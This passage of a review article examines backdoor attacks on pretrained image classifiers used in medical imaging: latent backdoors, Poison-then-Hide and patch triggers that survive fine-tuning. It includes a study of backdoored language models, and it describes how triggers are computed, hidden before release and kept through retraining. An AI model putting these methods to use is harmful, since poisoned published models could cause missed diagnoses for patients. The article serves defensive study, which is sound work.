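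Gu and colleagues increased the damage by amplifying the signal into those neurons before releasing the US network. A twentyfold increase cut accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%. They report a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but their results show 68.3% on clean signs, which is 4.4 points below the student trained from a clean teacher and 6.6 points below the backdoored student without amplification.

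### A trigger for a class the teacher does not have

To get a chosen answer from the student, the attacker has to make the frozen layers represent triggered images much as they represent images of the target class. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *Regula Sub-rosa* that this is possible even when the teacher doesn't have the target class. They call the result a latent backdoor because it does nothing until a developer builds a student that includes the class. In one of their examples, the teacher recognises celebrities and the target is someone a company will later add to its own face recognition system.

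The attacker needs some images of the target class and some of similar classes. With these, the attacker temporarily trains the teacher to recognise the target class and computes a trigger that moves the internal values of any image towards those of the target. Further training then changes the teacher's weights to make this total small:

error on ordinary images + λ · distance between the internal values of triggered images and those typical of the target class

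The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. Finally, the attacker restores the teacher's original last layer. This removes the target class from the teacher's outputs, so a class-by-class check of the teacher will not find the backdoor.

Yao and colleagues state the frozen-layer argument as a lemma. If a student model freezes the layers up to the altered one and includes the target class, it should assign triggered images to that class about as often as it recognises genuine images of the class. They tested this on four non-medical tasks.

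| Student's task | Frozen layers | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with an honest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 100.0% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 100.0% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 100.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Most of the triggered images came from classes the student did not have, so few could have belonged to the target class. On the digit task, random guessing among five classes would still pick the target a fifth of the time. Yao and colleagues describe accuracy on clean images as comparable to that of students built from a clean teacher. This is true of three tasks, but the face model's accuracy was 5.6 percentage points lower.

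The attack needed few images of the target. Yao and colleagues used at most 50, and a single image still gave average success rates between 47% and 92%, depending on the task. They also tried images from a different source than the student's training data, which is closer to what a real attacker would have. Phone photographs of stop signs were enough for 100% success against a traffic-sign student model. The trigger had to be computed for the target, since random patterns worked less than 20% of the time.

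The attack's main weakness was that Yao and colleagues could implant the backdoor only near the end of the network, in the last convolutional layer or the first layer after it. Attempts at earlier layers largely failed, which they attribute to the very large number of values those layers produce. In the face model, they altered layer 14 of 16, and the attack success rate fell to 0% when the developer retrained any earlier layer.

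A developer who follows common advice might train only the student's last layer. Yao and colleagues point out that tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested this, and an attacker can publish the same suggestion with the altered teacher. Medical developers may follow it less often. According to the review *An overview of deep learning in medical imaging* (2022), medical tasks need training in more layers than other vision tasks, for which the last few are often enough. The frozen-layer argument is close to a proof, but it therefore covers only some of the ways developers build medical student models.

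### Brain scans and heart traces

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on medical data in 2020. In the notation above, the attacker who tampers only with the teacher can change f, while the attacker who also has access to the fine-tuning can change both f and g. Both attackers select a few neurons, compute a trigger that activates them strongly, and adjust some of the weights between those neurons and the output, without retraining the whole network.

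The attacker chooses neurons to try to keep the backdoor intact if the developer retrains the model. Training adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal that passes through it. A neuron that outputs zero for every clean image passes no signal, so training on clean images leaves its connections unchanged. But a developer can delete such neurons without reducing accuracy, a defence called pruning. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked neurons by their activity on clean images. They picked some with low activity, but enough that deleting them would make the model perform worse, and checked that retraining on public data barely changed them.

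Selecting neurons this way roughly doubled the attack's success rate on two of Wang and colleagues' datasets. On faces, the attack succeeded on 95.4% of images with the selected neurons and 48.2% with random ones. On electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, the figures were 93.3% and 45.1%. They did not report this comparison for MRI.

For the MRI test, they used a public set of 253 brain images, 155 with a tumour and 98 without. They added altered copies to bring the total to 2,065 images, trained a ResNet on 80% of the data and set the rest aside. The aim was for tumour scans with the trigger to be classified as normal. The table gives the results for all their datasets. Its last column adds back the accuracy loss reported for each manipulated model.

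| Data | Attack success, training data | Attack success, other data | Clean accuracy, manipulated model | Clean accuracy, genuine model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 93.2% | 99.2% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| ECG as a signal | 91.3% | 98.4% | 90.8% | 92.3% |
| ECG as a picture | 94.7% | 99.8% | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| Faces | 96.8% | 100.0% | 74.2% | 75.8% |

The MRI success rates overstate the effect of the trigger because they include tumour scans that the model already classified as normal without it. The manipulated model misclassified 23.9% of clean images. If those mistakes fell evenly on the two classes, the flip rate was about 69% on the training data and 75% on the other data.

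Wang and colleagues call the other data external, but the MRI portion is the remaining 20% of the same collection. They appear to have split the images after making the altered copies, in which case versions of one patient's scan could be in both parts. The result is weak evidence about scans from another hospital.

The MRI figures also come from the manipulated model with no defence applied. Wang and colleagues tested pruning and retraining against the attack only on faces and ECGs. Their MRI experiment shows that someone can put a backdoor of this kind into a tumour classifier without the original training data, but whether the backdoor would outlast a developer's later fine-tuning on MRI scans remains open.

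When each weight could change only very slightly, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of triggered inputs if it changed f alone, compared with more than 40% if it changed both f and g. An attacker with access to both could leave g unchanged, so the gap must come from the attack method rather than the extra access.

### When every layer moves

If the developer fine-tunes the whole network, f changes too, and the proof no longer applies. The argument about silent neurons still partly holds, because clean images don't directly cause training to adjust them. But changes in earlier layers can make a silent neuron active on clean images, or stop the trigger from reaching it. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, including those of silent neurons.

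Another way to approach the problem is to ask how far the weights can travel. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, designed an attack for students whose layers are all retrained, and they include a mathematical limit on this distance. It depends on four quantities:

- G is the size of the gradient at the start. The gradient is the direction and steepness with which the error changes as the weights change.
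- L is the smoothness constant, which limits how quickly the gradient itself can change.
- h is the step size.
- T is the number of training steps.

The derivation is short. After the weights have moved a distance d, the gradient can have grown by at most L · d, so its size is at most G + L · d. One more step adds at most h times that amount:

next distance ≤ (1 + hL) · d + hG

Starting from zero and repeating this T times gives the bound:

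distance after T steps ≤ (G / L) · ((1 + hL)^T − 1)

The limit grows exponentially with the number of training steps. With G = 1, L = 10 and h = 0.001, it is 0.17 after 100 steps, 14 after 500 and about 2,100 after 1,000. If all 23 million weights in an encoder move equally, a distance of 0.17 changes each weight by about 0.00004. A distance of 2,100 changes each by 0.44, far more than the size of a typical weight, so the limit would allow training to replace everything the teacher had learned.

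Training may stay far below this limit. If the gradient kept its initial size, 1,000 steps would cover a distance of at most 1. Jin and colleagues mention a simpler estimate, G · T · h, which gives the same figure. But this estimate approximates the bound only while h · L · T is well below 1, and here it reaches 10.

A thousand steps is not long for medical fine-tuning. A step is one update of the weights, which developers usually make after each small batch of images. With batches of 32, one pass through the 4,509 brain MRI slices in Kršul and colleagues' training set takes 141 steps, so 1,000 steps is about seven passes.

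The proof also assumes conditions that ordinary fine-tuning may not meet. Each step must use the whole training set, and the smoothness limit must hold everywhere within the distance the bound allows. If the limit held only up to a distance of 1 in the example, the bound would cover 1,000 steps only if the initial gradient were below about 0.0005. A student usually starts with a random last layer and makes many mistakes, so its first gradient is unlikely to be that small.

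Jin and colleagues derive a related result about rehearsal. An attacker who cannot see the developer's images can fine-tune copies of the teacher on surrogate data, meaning images that resemble the developer's, and search for a trigger that works on those copies. If the real training run stays close enough to a rehearsed one, the trigger will work there as well. The limit on the gap between the two runs is

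gap after T steps ≤ (1 + hL)^T · D + (r / L) · ((1 + hL)^T − 1)

where D is the gap at the start and r is the largest difference between the two gradients. With the same numbers as before, the initial gap can grow 2.7 times in 100 steps and about 21,000 times in 1,000. This result, too, guarantees something useful only for short training.

Neither result explains the most surprising feature of the attack, which is that the backdoor becomes active only after the developer fine-tunes the model on clean images. Jin and colleagues train the teacher to ignore the trigger before they release it. If anything, a limit on how far fine-tuning moves the model would predict the opposite, because a student that stayed very close to the released teacher should go on ignoring the trigger. Jin and colleagues say that their theory does not explain the reactivation and that the main evidence for the reactivation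 is their experiments. An explanation would have to show how training on clean images raises the target class's score on images with the trigger.

### How far medical fine-tuning moves a network

Researchers have directly measured how much fine-tuning changes a model, mostly to learn why pretraining helps. Some compute the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Others compare a layer's outputs for the same images before and after, using similarity scores called CCA and CKA, where 1 means the two sets of outputs have essentially the same pattern.

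In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found that larger networks changed less than small ones during training on two large medical imaging tasks. The pretrained weights mattered most in the lowest layers, which process the image first. They attribute some of the effects of pretraining to the size of standard networks, which have many more weights than the medical tasks need. A large teacher would therefore seem the better choice for an attacker, since fine-tuning would change less of it.

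The choice of teacher also affects how much fine-tuning changes a network, but the evidence on which teachers change less is mixed. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet and on RadImageNet, a collection of radiology images, after fine-tuning on knee images. The ImageNet network changed less, although ImageNet's photographs have little in common with knee scans. The two networks were also less alike after fine-tuning than before, so training on the same images did not lead them to the same solution. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026), which studies how to choose a source dataset for transfer learning, found the more intuitive pattern, that weights moved less when the source images resembled the new ones. It found the same pattern with CKA, so the disagreement with the knee study is not simply due to one study measuring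 weights and the other outputs.

Distances are also hard to compare across layers. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) divides each layer's distance by its number of weights, which makes large layers look more stable. If each of n weights changes by the same amount c, the distance is c√n, and dividing by n leaves c/√n. A layer with a hundred times as many weights then gets one-tenth the score for the same change per weight.

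Fine-tuning on medical images probably changes a network more than fine-tuning on some other kinds of images. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet networks on artworks and found that they stayed closer to the original than an earlier study had reported for X-rays. Later layers were also less similar to the original than earlier ones. Some of this drop is expected, because a change in an early layer changes the output of later layers even if their own weights stay the same.

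These measurements are unfavorable to an attacker who relies on a latent backdoor. Yao and colleagues could implant theirs only near the end of the network, where fine-tuning changes the outputs most. Fine-tuning changes the outputs of the early layers less, but their attack largely failed there.

Researchers compute similarity scores on ordinary images, however, and a neuron that responds only to a trigger outputs nothing on those. A layer could therefore keep or lose its response to the trigger regardless of how much it changes by this measure. The total distance between weights is also limited, because a small change in the few connections that a backdoor depends on can matter more than a large change elsewhere. To learn whether a backdoor survives, researchers have to fine-tune a backdoored teacher and test the student with the trigger.

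### How fine-tuning can overwrite a backdoor

The attacker trains the teacher to classify ordinary images correctly and to assign triggered images to the target class. Clean fine-tuning trains only for correct classification of ordinary images, so it does nothing to preserve the backdoor. The backdoor survives only if the weights that produce it happen to change little, or if the student's real task depends on the same weights. Jin and colleagues suggest that the second possibility helps their attack. They train the teacher on the genuine task, medical or otherwise, and the backdoor at the same time, so that both rely on the same features and fine-tuning cannot easily remove the backdoor while keeping the task.

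The clearest case of overwriting is the fall to 0% that Yao and colleagues reported. Fine-tuning on clean X-rays only partly removed the backdoor from Matsuo and Takemoto's COVID-19 network. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened or erased backdoors. Their own attack failed completely when the developer's data included correctly labelled, untriggered copies of all the images the researchers had poisoned. It also failed when they had prepared the teacher with photographs of house numbers and the developer fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, even though both datasets had the same ten classes.

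Retraining every layer would therefore seem safer for a developer who doubts the teacher, but it can lower accuracy when images are scarce. In Yao and colleagues' face experiment, clean accuracy fell as they retrained more layers on the same amount of data. As a compromise, they propose that the developer estimate the earliest layer an attacker could have altered and retrain the network from there. They expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could implant a backdoor in an earlier layer, so the developer would have to retrain more of the network, possibly all of it.

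## Experiments in which every layer is retrained

Most early tests of teacher backdoors left part of the teacher frozen. *BadNets* froze the convolutional layers because developers commonly did so at the time. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which poisons the fine-tuning images instead of the teacher, predicted that the attack would weaken as the developer fine-tunes more layers, because fine-tuning changes the features the attack depends on. A version aimed at an earlier layer still worked fairly well when the final three layers were trained from scratch, but the convolutional layers remained frozen.

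Two later studies retrained every layer and seem to disagree about whether backdoors survive. Matsuo and Takemoto (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Transfer Learning from Natural Images*, found that a simple patch backdoor survived in seven of ten network designs. Jin and colleagues found that earlier attacks mostly fail under full retraining, but built a new one that often succeeds. Each study includes one medical task.

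### Ten backdoored ImageNet networks

Matsuo and Takemoto further trained ten networks, already pretrained on ImageNet, on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. They placed a white square of five by five pixels near the lower right corner of 10,000 of these photographs and changed their labels to "tench", a freshwater fish. The backdoored networks then classified about 95% of photographs with the square as tench, compared with about 0.1% for clean networks. Most of the backdoored networks were roughly as accurate as before on ordinary photographs, but VGG-16 and VGG-19 had error rates about 20% higher.

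The researchers then acted as an unsuspecting developer would, replacing the last layer and fine-tuning every layer on clean images for four tasks. The medical task used 1,800 chest X-rays, half normal and half showing pneumonia, and a test set with 270 of each. The attacker knew nothing about the medical task. As a control, Matsuo and Takemoto built the same students from untouched networks and added the square to their test images too.

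A pneumonia classifier has no fish class, so the attack had no target class in the student. Matsuo and Takemoto instead reported the share of triggered images assigned to whichever class received the most, computed over the whole test set. A rate near 50% therefore means that the trigger had no effect. The last column of the table converts these rates to flip rates, as before. Matsuo and Takemoto give no network sizes, so the sizes in the table come from the standard designs and exclude the final fully connected layers.

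| Network | Encoder weights, millions | Clean accuracy | Class reported | Attack success | Same trigger, honest teacher | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 | 97.6% | Normal | 50.2% | 48.5% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 97.4% | Pneumonia | 96.3% | 53.5% | 93% |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.6 | 97.6% | Pneumonia | 100% | 49.4% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 | 93.3% | Pneumonia | 56.9% | 54.8% | 14% |
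| DenseNet-201 | 18.3 | 98.7% | Pneumonia | 97.9% | 51.3% | 96% |
| VGG-19 | 20.0 | 97.8% | Pneumonia | 51.9% | 48.3% | 4% |
| Xception | 20.9 | 95.9% | Normal | 100% | 48.9% | 100% |
| InceptionV3 | 21.8 | 97.6% | Normal | 100% | 50.9% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 97.2% | Pneumonia | 87.4% | 50.2% | 75% |
| Inception-ResNetV2 | 54.3 | 97.2% | Pneumonia | 100% | 51.3% | 100% |

The backdoor clearly survived in seven networks, and in six of them it changed nearly every prediction it could. The white square did not affect the control students, which were built from clean teachers, so the square alone does not explain the changed predictions. Accuracy on clean images did not reveal the backdoor. In five of the ten designs, the student built from the backdoored teacher was more accurate than the one built from the clean teacher.

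The 14% for VGG-16 is probably an artefact. That student misclassified 36 of the 540 clean images. If all 36 were normal X-rays classified as pneumonia, the student already put 306 images in the pneumonia class without the trigger, compared with 307 with it.

The attacker could not choose the direction of the error. The trigger made Xception and InceptionV3 classify pneumonia as normal, which could leave a patient untreated. It made the other five networks that kept the backdoor classify healthy lungs as diseased. Matsuo and Takemoto also tried other false labels for InceptionV3, including "timber wolf" and "burrito", and the success rates hardly changed.

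One likely explanation is that the teacher learned to give every image with the square similar internal values, whatever else the image showed, and that clean fine-tuning did not undo this. The new last layer then assigns all of these images to the same class, and which class it is depends largely on chance. With only two classes, such a disturbance looks like a perfect attack on one of them.

### Do large networks keep backdoors better?

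Matsuo and Takemoto attribute the backdoor's survival to the size of the network. A network with far more weights than its task needs can hold a backdoor in weights the task does not use, and they cite Raghu and colleagues' finding that large networks change little during fine-tuning. They describe VGG-16, VGG-19 and MobileNet as relatively small, and suggest that developers could use a simpler network as a defence, though this might reduce accuracy.

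The weight counts do not support this explanation. MobileNetV2 is the smallest of the ten networks, but DenseNet-121 is the next smallest and kept its backdoor almost completely. VGG-16 has twice as many encoder weights as DenseNet-121 and lost its backdoor, and VGG-19 is larger than any of the three DenseNets. The counts above also favor the explanation, because they leave out VGG's large fully connected layers. Matsuo and Takemoto say they replaced only the last layer of each network. If they kept the two fully connected layers before it, their VGG-16 student had about 134 million weights, more than twice as many as any network that kept the backdoor.

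None of these networks was small for the task either, since even MobileNetV2 has more than a thousand weights for each of the 1,800 training images.

The results for aerial photographs support the same conclusion. This task had five classes, and 1,540 of the 2,125 test images were "normal", the class that Matsuo and Takemoto reported for every network. DenseNet-121 had an attack success rate of 99.2%, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 97%. The larger DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 reached 77.2% and 75.6%, or flip rates of only about 17% and 11%, so the smallest of the three kept the backdoor best. Inception-ResNetV2, the largest encoder of the ten, reached 88.8%, a flip rate of about 59%.

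Other features of the VGG networks could explain their results. Planting the backdoor had already reduced their accuracy on ImageNet, so their teachers may have been worse from the start. VGG also lacks the shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers in ResNets and DenseNets. The lack of shortcuts cannot fully explain the results, because MobileNetV2 lost its backdoor despite having them and InceptionV3, which has none, kept its backdoor. Coduri's brain MRI experiments show that both VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 can learn a backdoor well from poisoned clinical images, so their difficulty is in keeping one through clean training.

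Matsuo and Takemoto report one number for each network and task, without the spread between repeated runs. Some of the differences between networks may therefore be due to chance, although chance is not the obvious explanation for a gap as wide as 100% to 52% on chest X-rays. The evidence that small networks are safer comes from only one design, so a developer who chooses a small network has no guarantee of safety.

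### How Poison-then-Hide works

Jin and colleagues set the attacker a harder task. The trigger must produce a class chosen in advance, and the backdoor must be inactive when the attacker publishes the teacher and survive the retraining of every layer. But their attacker also knows more, and can guess what kind of classifier the developer will build and collect surrogate data for it, such as public chest X-rays for a pneumonia classifier.

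The attack has three stages.

1. **Choose a trigger on simulated students.** The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean teacher on surrogate data, as a developer might. They then compute one faint pattern that makes all these simulated students answer with the target class, while the unmodified teacher does not. The pattern covers the whole image but changes no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range.
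2. **Teach the task and the backdoor together.** The attacker trains the teacher on clean surrogate images with correct labels and on triggered ones labelled with the target class. Meanwhile, penalties keep the teacher close to its original weights and answers, so that it remains usable as an ImageNet network.
3. **Suppress the backdoor before release.** The attacker trains the teacher a little more, now penalising it whenever the target class scores too high on a triggered image. The published network then answers such images with some other class. Fine-tuning on clean images brings the backdoor back.

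Jin and colleagues first tested this on satellite photographs in 45 classes, with "parking lot" as the target and ResNet-50 as the network. The attack success rate was 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. They compared it with four older attacks. One was Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor. The others were NeuBA, which ties the trigger to particular internal values in the encoder; Hibernated Backdoor, which is designed to make clean training push the weights in the same direction as malicious training would; and FAB, which prepares the weights for activation by simulating later fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the four older attacks had success rates between 2% and 22%.

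In further tests on the satellite task, teachers that had learned the genuine task better before release tended to produce students with a stronger backdoor, though the correlation was moderate (0.54). Learning the task was clearly not enough by itself, since Hibernated Backdoor's teacher reached 68% accuracy on it but its students followed the trigger only 12% of the time. The trigger pattern also mattered. When Jin and colleagues replaced their computed pattern with random noise or regular waves, the teacher learned the backdoor but fine-tuning largely erased it.

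The rehearsal also has to resemble what the developer will do. In tests on images of house numbers, a trigger computed on a single simulated student was unreliable, and using poorly trained simulated students cut the success rate from about 51% to 26%. Suppression seems to help only with concealment. Leaving out the suppression term lowered the final success rate from 59% to 52%, and changing its strength had little consistent effect.

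### Tumour patches from an unseen hospital

The medical test used Camelyon17, a collection of small image patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes. A classifier detects whether a patch contains breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Jin and colleagues chose "no tumor" as the target class because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. Their simulated developer fine-tuned every layer on clean patches from three hospitals and tested the student on patches from a fourth.

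The experiments used three pretrained encoders. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network like those in Matsuo and Takemoto's experiment. CLIP was trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 was trained on images without labels. Both are transformers, a newer design that divides an image into pieces and computes how they relate. The figures are averages over five runs. The CLIP flip rates are estimates that assume half of the test patches are free of tumour.

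| Encoder | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Poison-then-Hide | 88.0% | 91.9% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Hibernated Backdoor | 87.8% | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50 | FAB | 85.8% | 87.8% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Latent backdoor | 83.3% | 57.0% | 1.9% |
| CLIP | Poison-then-Hide | 94.2% | 73.3% | about 47% |
| CLIP | FAB | 93.8% | 64.0% | about 28% |
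| DINOv2 | Poison-then-Hide | 99.3% | 71.5% | 40.5% |
| DINOv2 | FAB | 99.3% | 51.7% | 23.2% |
| DINOv2 | Latent backdoor | 98.5% | 33.9% | 2.5% |

The flip rates are much lower than the attack success rates. For ResNet-50, Poison-then-Hide changed about 72% of the tumour patches to "no tumor", which is still dangerous but 20 percentage points below its attack success rate. The gap is larger for the latent backdoor, which had an attack success rate of 57.0% even though the trigger changed fewer than 2% of tumour patches. Nearly all the other patches counted as successes either had no tumour or were already misclassified by the student.

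DINOv2 was the most accurate encoder, and the new attack had its lowest flip rate on it. A developer who chose DINOv2 for its accuracy would still have a classifier that missed two in five tumour patches containing the trigger. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to attack than ResNet-50 because clean fine-tuning changes its internal features more.

In the pathology experiments, the older attacks Hibernated Backdoor and FAB still changed ResNet-50's predictions for more than half of the tumour patches after developers retrained every layer. On test patches from the same hospitals as the training data, these two attacks and the newer Poison-then-Hide all had success rates between 97.3% and 97.8%. Poison-then-Hide's advantage at the unseen hospital is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for its flip rate is about 12 points either way, and the interval for Hibernated Backdoor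 is wider. Over ten paired runs, Poison-then-Hide led by 3.6 points in attack success on ResNet-50. On CLIP it led FAB by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

The new method does stand out in how accurate the published teacher remains. The ResNet-50 that Jin and colleagues prepared for the pathology attack still classified 75.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 65.5% for the version prepared with Hibernated Backdoor and only 30.4% for the one prepared with FAB. A developer who ran a standard ImageNet test on the FAB network would know at once that something was wrong with it.

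The test on the unseen hospital is also limited, because the attacker's surrogate patches come from the same Camelyon17 collection as the developer's, although no patch appears in both sets. The experiment shows that a student model can carry the backdoor to patients at a new hospital, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would work if the attacker's images came from elsewhere.

A second satellite test addresses that problem more directly. The attacker prepared the teacher with one image collection, and the developer fine-tuned and tested the student on another that also had a "parking lot" class. Poison-then-Hide had flip rates of 87.5% on ResNet-50, 48.9% on CLIP and 39.7% on DINOv2. None of the older targeted attacks exceeded 18% on any of the three models. Two collections of the same kind can be similar enough for the attack to work, at least for pictures of parking lots.

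### When the attacker guesses wrong

The attacker has to foresee the kind of task and the meaning of the target class, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the backdoor transfers to unrelated tasks. In their digit experiment, a backdoor prepared on house numbers failed on handwritten digits, which helps show where transfer stops. The experiment used a ResNet-18 with the digit 2 as the target.

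| Developer fine-tunes on | Test images | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.4% | 45.2% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.2% | 1.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 0.04% |

The middle row uses the same students as the top row, so fine-tuning had not removed their backdoor, yet the trigger almost stopped working when placed on handwritten digits. The trigger apparently depends on the kind of image around it. An attacker would therefore have to predict what the scans will look like as well as what the classifier is for.

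It is unclear how different two sets of scans can be before the attack fails. Chest X-rays from two hospitals share most of their structure, whereas a photograph of a house number and a pen stroke on a plain background share little except the digit. Jin and colleagues also added random noise to the satellite images. A moderate amount reduced clean accuracy from 89.5% to 74.1% and attack success from 93.9% to 36.3%, so the noise weakened the backdoor more than it reduced accuracy on the task. Patches from the unseen hospital tend to be darker than those used for fine-tuning, but the attack still worked on them.

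The attack does not require full retraining. In one run with images of house numbers, the developer used LoRA, a parameter-efficient method that changed only 2.5% of the weights. The attack success rate was 55%, about the same as with full fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues treat this single run as evidence that activation is possible, and do not extend the result to other parameter-efficient methods.

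### Is it the backdoor or the pattern?

Jin and colleagues report no test of the trigger on students built from a clean teacher, a control that Matsuo and Takemoto include. This control matters little for a plain white square, but it is essential for Poison-then-Hide, because the attacker computes the trigger on students of the clean teacher before tampering with anything. If the computation succeeds, the trigger is an adversarial example that misleads clean students on many images. Some of the 71.8% may therefore be unrelated to the backdoor.

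*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes one such pattern in pathology, computed against a single medical foundation model. The pattern substantially reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on that model and on six others that were not used to compute it. Nobody had tampered with any of the seven models.

A shared starting point seems to make such patterns more effective for some types of image but not others. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) reports that in radiology and ophthalmology, adversarial patterns transferred much better between ImageNet-pretrained models than between models trained from random weights. In pathology, pretraining had the opposite effect. The pathology result slightly weakens the suspicion about Camelyon17, but the radiology result would strengthen the same suspicion if someone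 repeated the experiment with chest X-rays.

Some of Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that the pattern itself accounts for part of the attack's success. On house numbers, the final success rate stayed between 55% and 62% whether the attacker altered 1% or 20% of the surrogate images. If the backdoor depended heavily on those images, a twentyfold increase would probably have changed the rate more. On same-hospital pathology patches, three quite different ways of tampering produced final success rates within half a percentage point of each other, which could happen if something other than the tampering determined the rate.

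Other results suggest a real backdoor, at least on satellite images. The strength of the backdoor was linked to how well the teacher had learned the task, which would be hard to explain if the teacher's preparation did not matter. The attack also failed when the developer's data included clean copies of all the poisoned images, and one would not expect those copies to protect a student against an ordinary adversarial pattern.

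For the pathology task, it remains open whether the flips come from a backdoor or from the trigger acting as an adversarial pattern. The missing experiment is to fine-tune the untouched ResNet-50 on the same patches, add the same trigger to the test images, and subtract the resulting flip rate from the reported one. A missed tumour harms the patient equally in either case, but the cause matters for prevention. Carefully checking the teacher's origin would protect a hospital from a backdoor but not from an adversarial pattern.

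### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Matsuo and Takemoto counted whichever class received the most triggered images, while Jin and colleagues chose the class beforehand. On the satellite task, which has 45 classes, the latent backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was 2.3%, about the same as one class's share of the images (2.2%) if the classes are equally common. A trigger that sent every image to a single wrong class other than the chosen one would score 0% on Jin and colleagues' measure and 100% on Matsuo and Takemoto's. Low scores for the older attacks therefore show that the attackers lost control of the answer, but the trigger may still have had an effect.

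Full retraining can remove a backdoor completely, as it did with NeuBA, one of the older attacks. NeuBA does not target a particular class, so Jin and colleagues counted any misclassification of a triggered image as a success for the attack. Even by this more lenient standard, the ResNet-50 student misclassified triggered patches from the unseen hospital about as often as clean ones (15.7% and 15.6%). The rates on satellite images were 7.5% for triggered images and 7.4% for clean ones.

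The studies also tested different attacks. None of the four attacks that Jin and colleagues compared with their own uses a plain bright square with a changed label, and they do not discuss Matsuo and Takemoto's results. A bright square is a strong signal in one place, whereas Jin and colleagues' trigger is spread thinly across the image. The encoders also differ in type. All ten of Matsuo and Takemoto's networks are convolutional, and the older attacks in Jin and colleagues' comparison did much better on ResNet-50 than on CLIP. The studies also used different amounts of fine-tuning data, which could matter too.

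The two studies have fairly similar results for the setup they share, a two-class ResNet-50 with every layer retrained. The estimated flip rate for the white square on chest X-rays was 75%. On tissue patches, Jin and colleagues measured 72% for their own attack and around 60% for two older ones. Full retraining therefore seems to be a poor defence in this setup, though the same may not be true for classifiers with dozens of classes. The comparison is loose because the triggers, images and measures all differ. Also, an attacker who needs a particular diagnosis cannot rely on the white square.

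No independent group appears to have published a medical replication of either study. Matsuo and Takemoto's own earlier work on COVID-Net comes closest to replicating their later result, since part of the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, but that teacher model had already learned the same X-ray task. Wang and colleagues did not test later fine-tuning in their brain MRI experiment. The claim that a backdoor survives full retraining in medical imaging thus depends on results from two tasks, chest X-rays and lymph node patches, each tested by one team.

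A useful replication would test the white square and Poison-then-Hide on the same medical images, with the target fixed in advance, several repeats, and students of a teacher with no backdoor as controls. It would also split the data by patient. Public teachers and public scans are enough for this, so the study is probably missing more from lack of interest than because of any practical obstacle.

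### Effects on tasks the attacker did not choose

The fish backdoor that disrupted a pneumonia classifier is an example of a wider problem. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied students built for tasks unrelated to the attacker's. Most of their experiments used text. They planted backdoors in four language models, froze the models, and trained a new last layer for each unrelated task. One backdoor was meant to make a model classify film reviews containing the word "Trump" as negative. With a new last layer for sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the same model put 99.9% of the entries containing the trigger under "animal".

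They also ran one test with images. They trained a ResNet-18 with a backdoor on small photographs of objects and animals, then adapted it to house numbers. To measure the side effect, they compared how often the student gave each answer with and without the trigger:

D = sum over classes of P · log(P / Q)

Here P is the share of triggered images that the student assigns to a class, and Q is the share of clean images it assigns to that class. D is 0 when the trigger doesn't change the share of images assigned to each class. In this test D was 1.05, almost entirely because the student classified 42.9% of triggered images as "9", compared with 4.2% of clean ones. It assigned almost no triggered images to "0", "4" or "6".

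Zhang and colleagues do not state which layers they retrained in the image test. Their student model seems not to have been very accurate, since it classified 22.9% of the clean images as "2", compared with 15.8% for Jin and colleagues' students, which were 97% accurate on house numbers. One explanation would be that the encoder was trained on objects and animals and then frozen. The result is therefore weak evidence about full retraining, and Matsuo and Takemoto's experiment on chest X-rays remains the better test.

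Side effects are not inevitable. When the developer in Jin and colleagues' experiment switched to handwritten digits, the trigger changed the share of images classified as "2", the target digit, by only 0.04 percentage points. They report the share only for that digit, so the trigger could still have caused some confusion among the others.

Because of side effects, one tampered teacher can harm more models, including a hospital's, even if the attacker did not have medicine in mind. Side effects also make the tampering easier to discover, because strange answers on an unrelated task may lead someone to investigate. Zhang and colleagues show that an attacker can reduce the risk of discovery by also training the model on several other tasks with the trigger present but the labels correct. In a test with one language model and a product-sorting task, this lowered D from 0.96 to 0.001, and the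 intended backdoor still worked. They tested this method only on text.

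## Experiments on medical foundation models and shared prompts

The students described so far have a last layer with one output for each diagnosis. Many medical foundation models instead combine an image encoder with a text encoder and classify a scan by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible diagnoses. An attacker can tamper with the image encoder, as before, or leave both encoders alone and tamper with the descriptions.

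### How an image-text model classifies a scan

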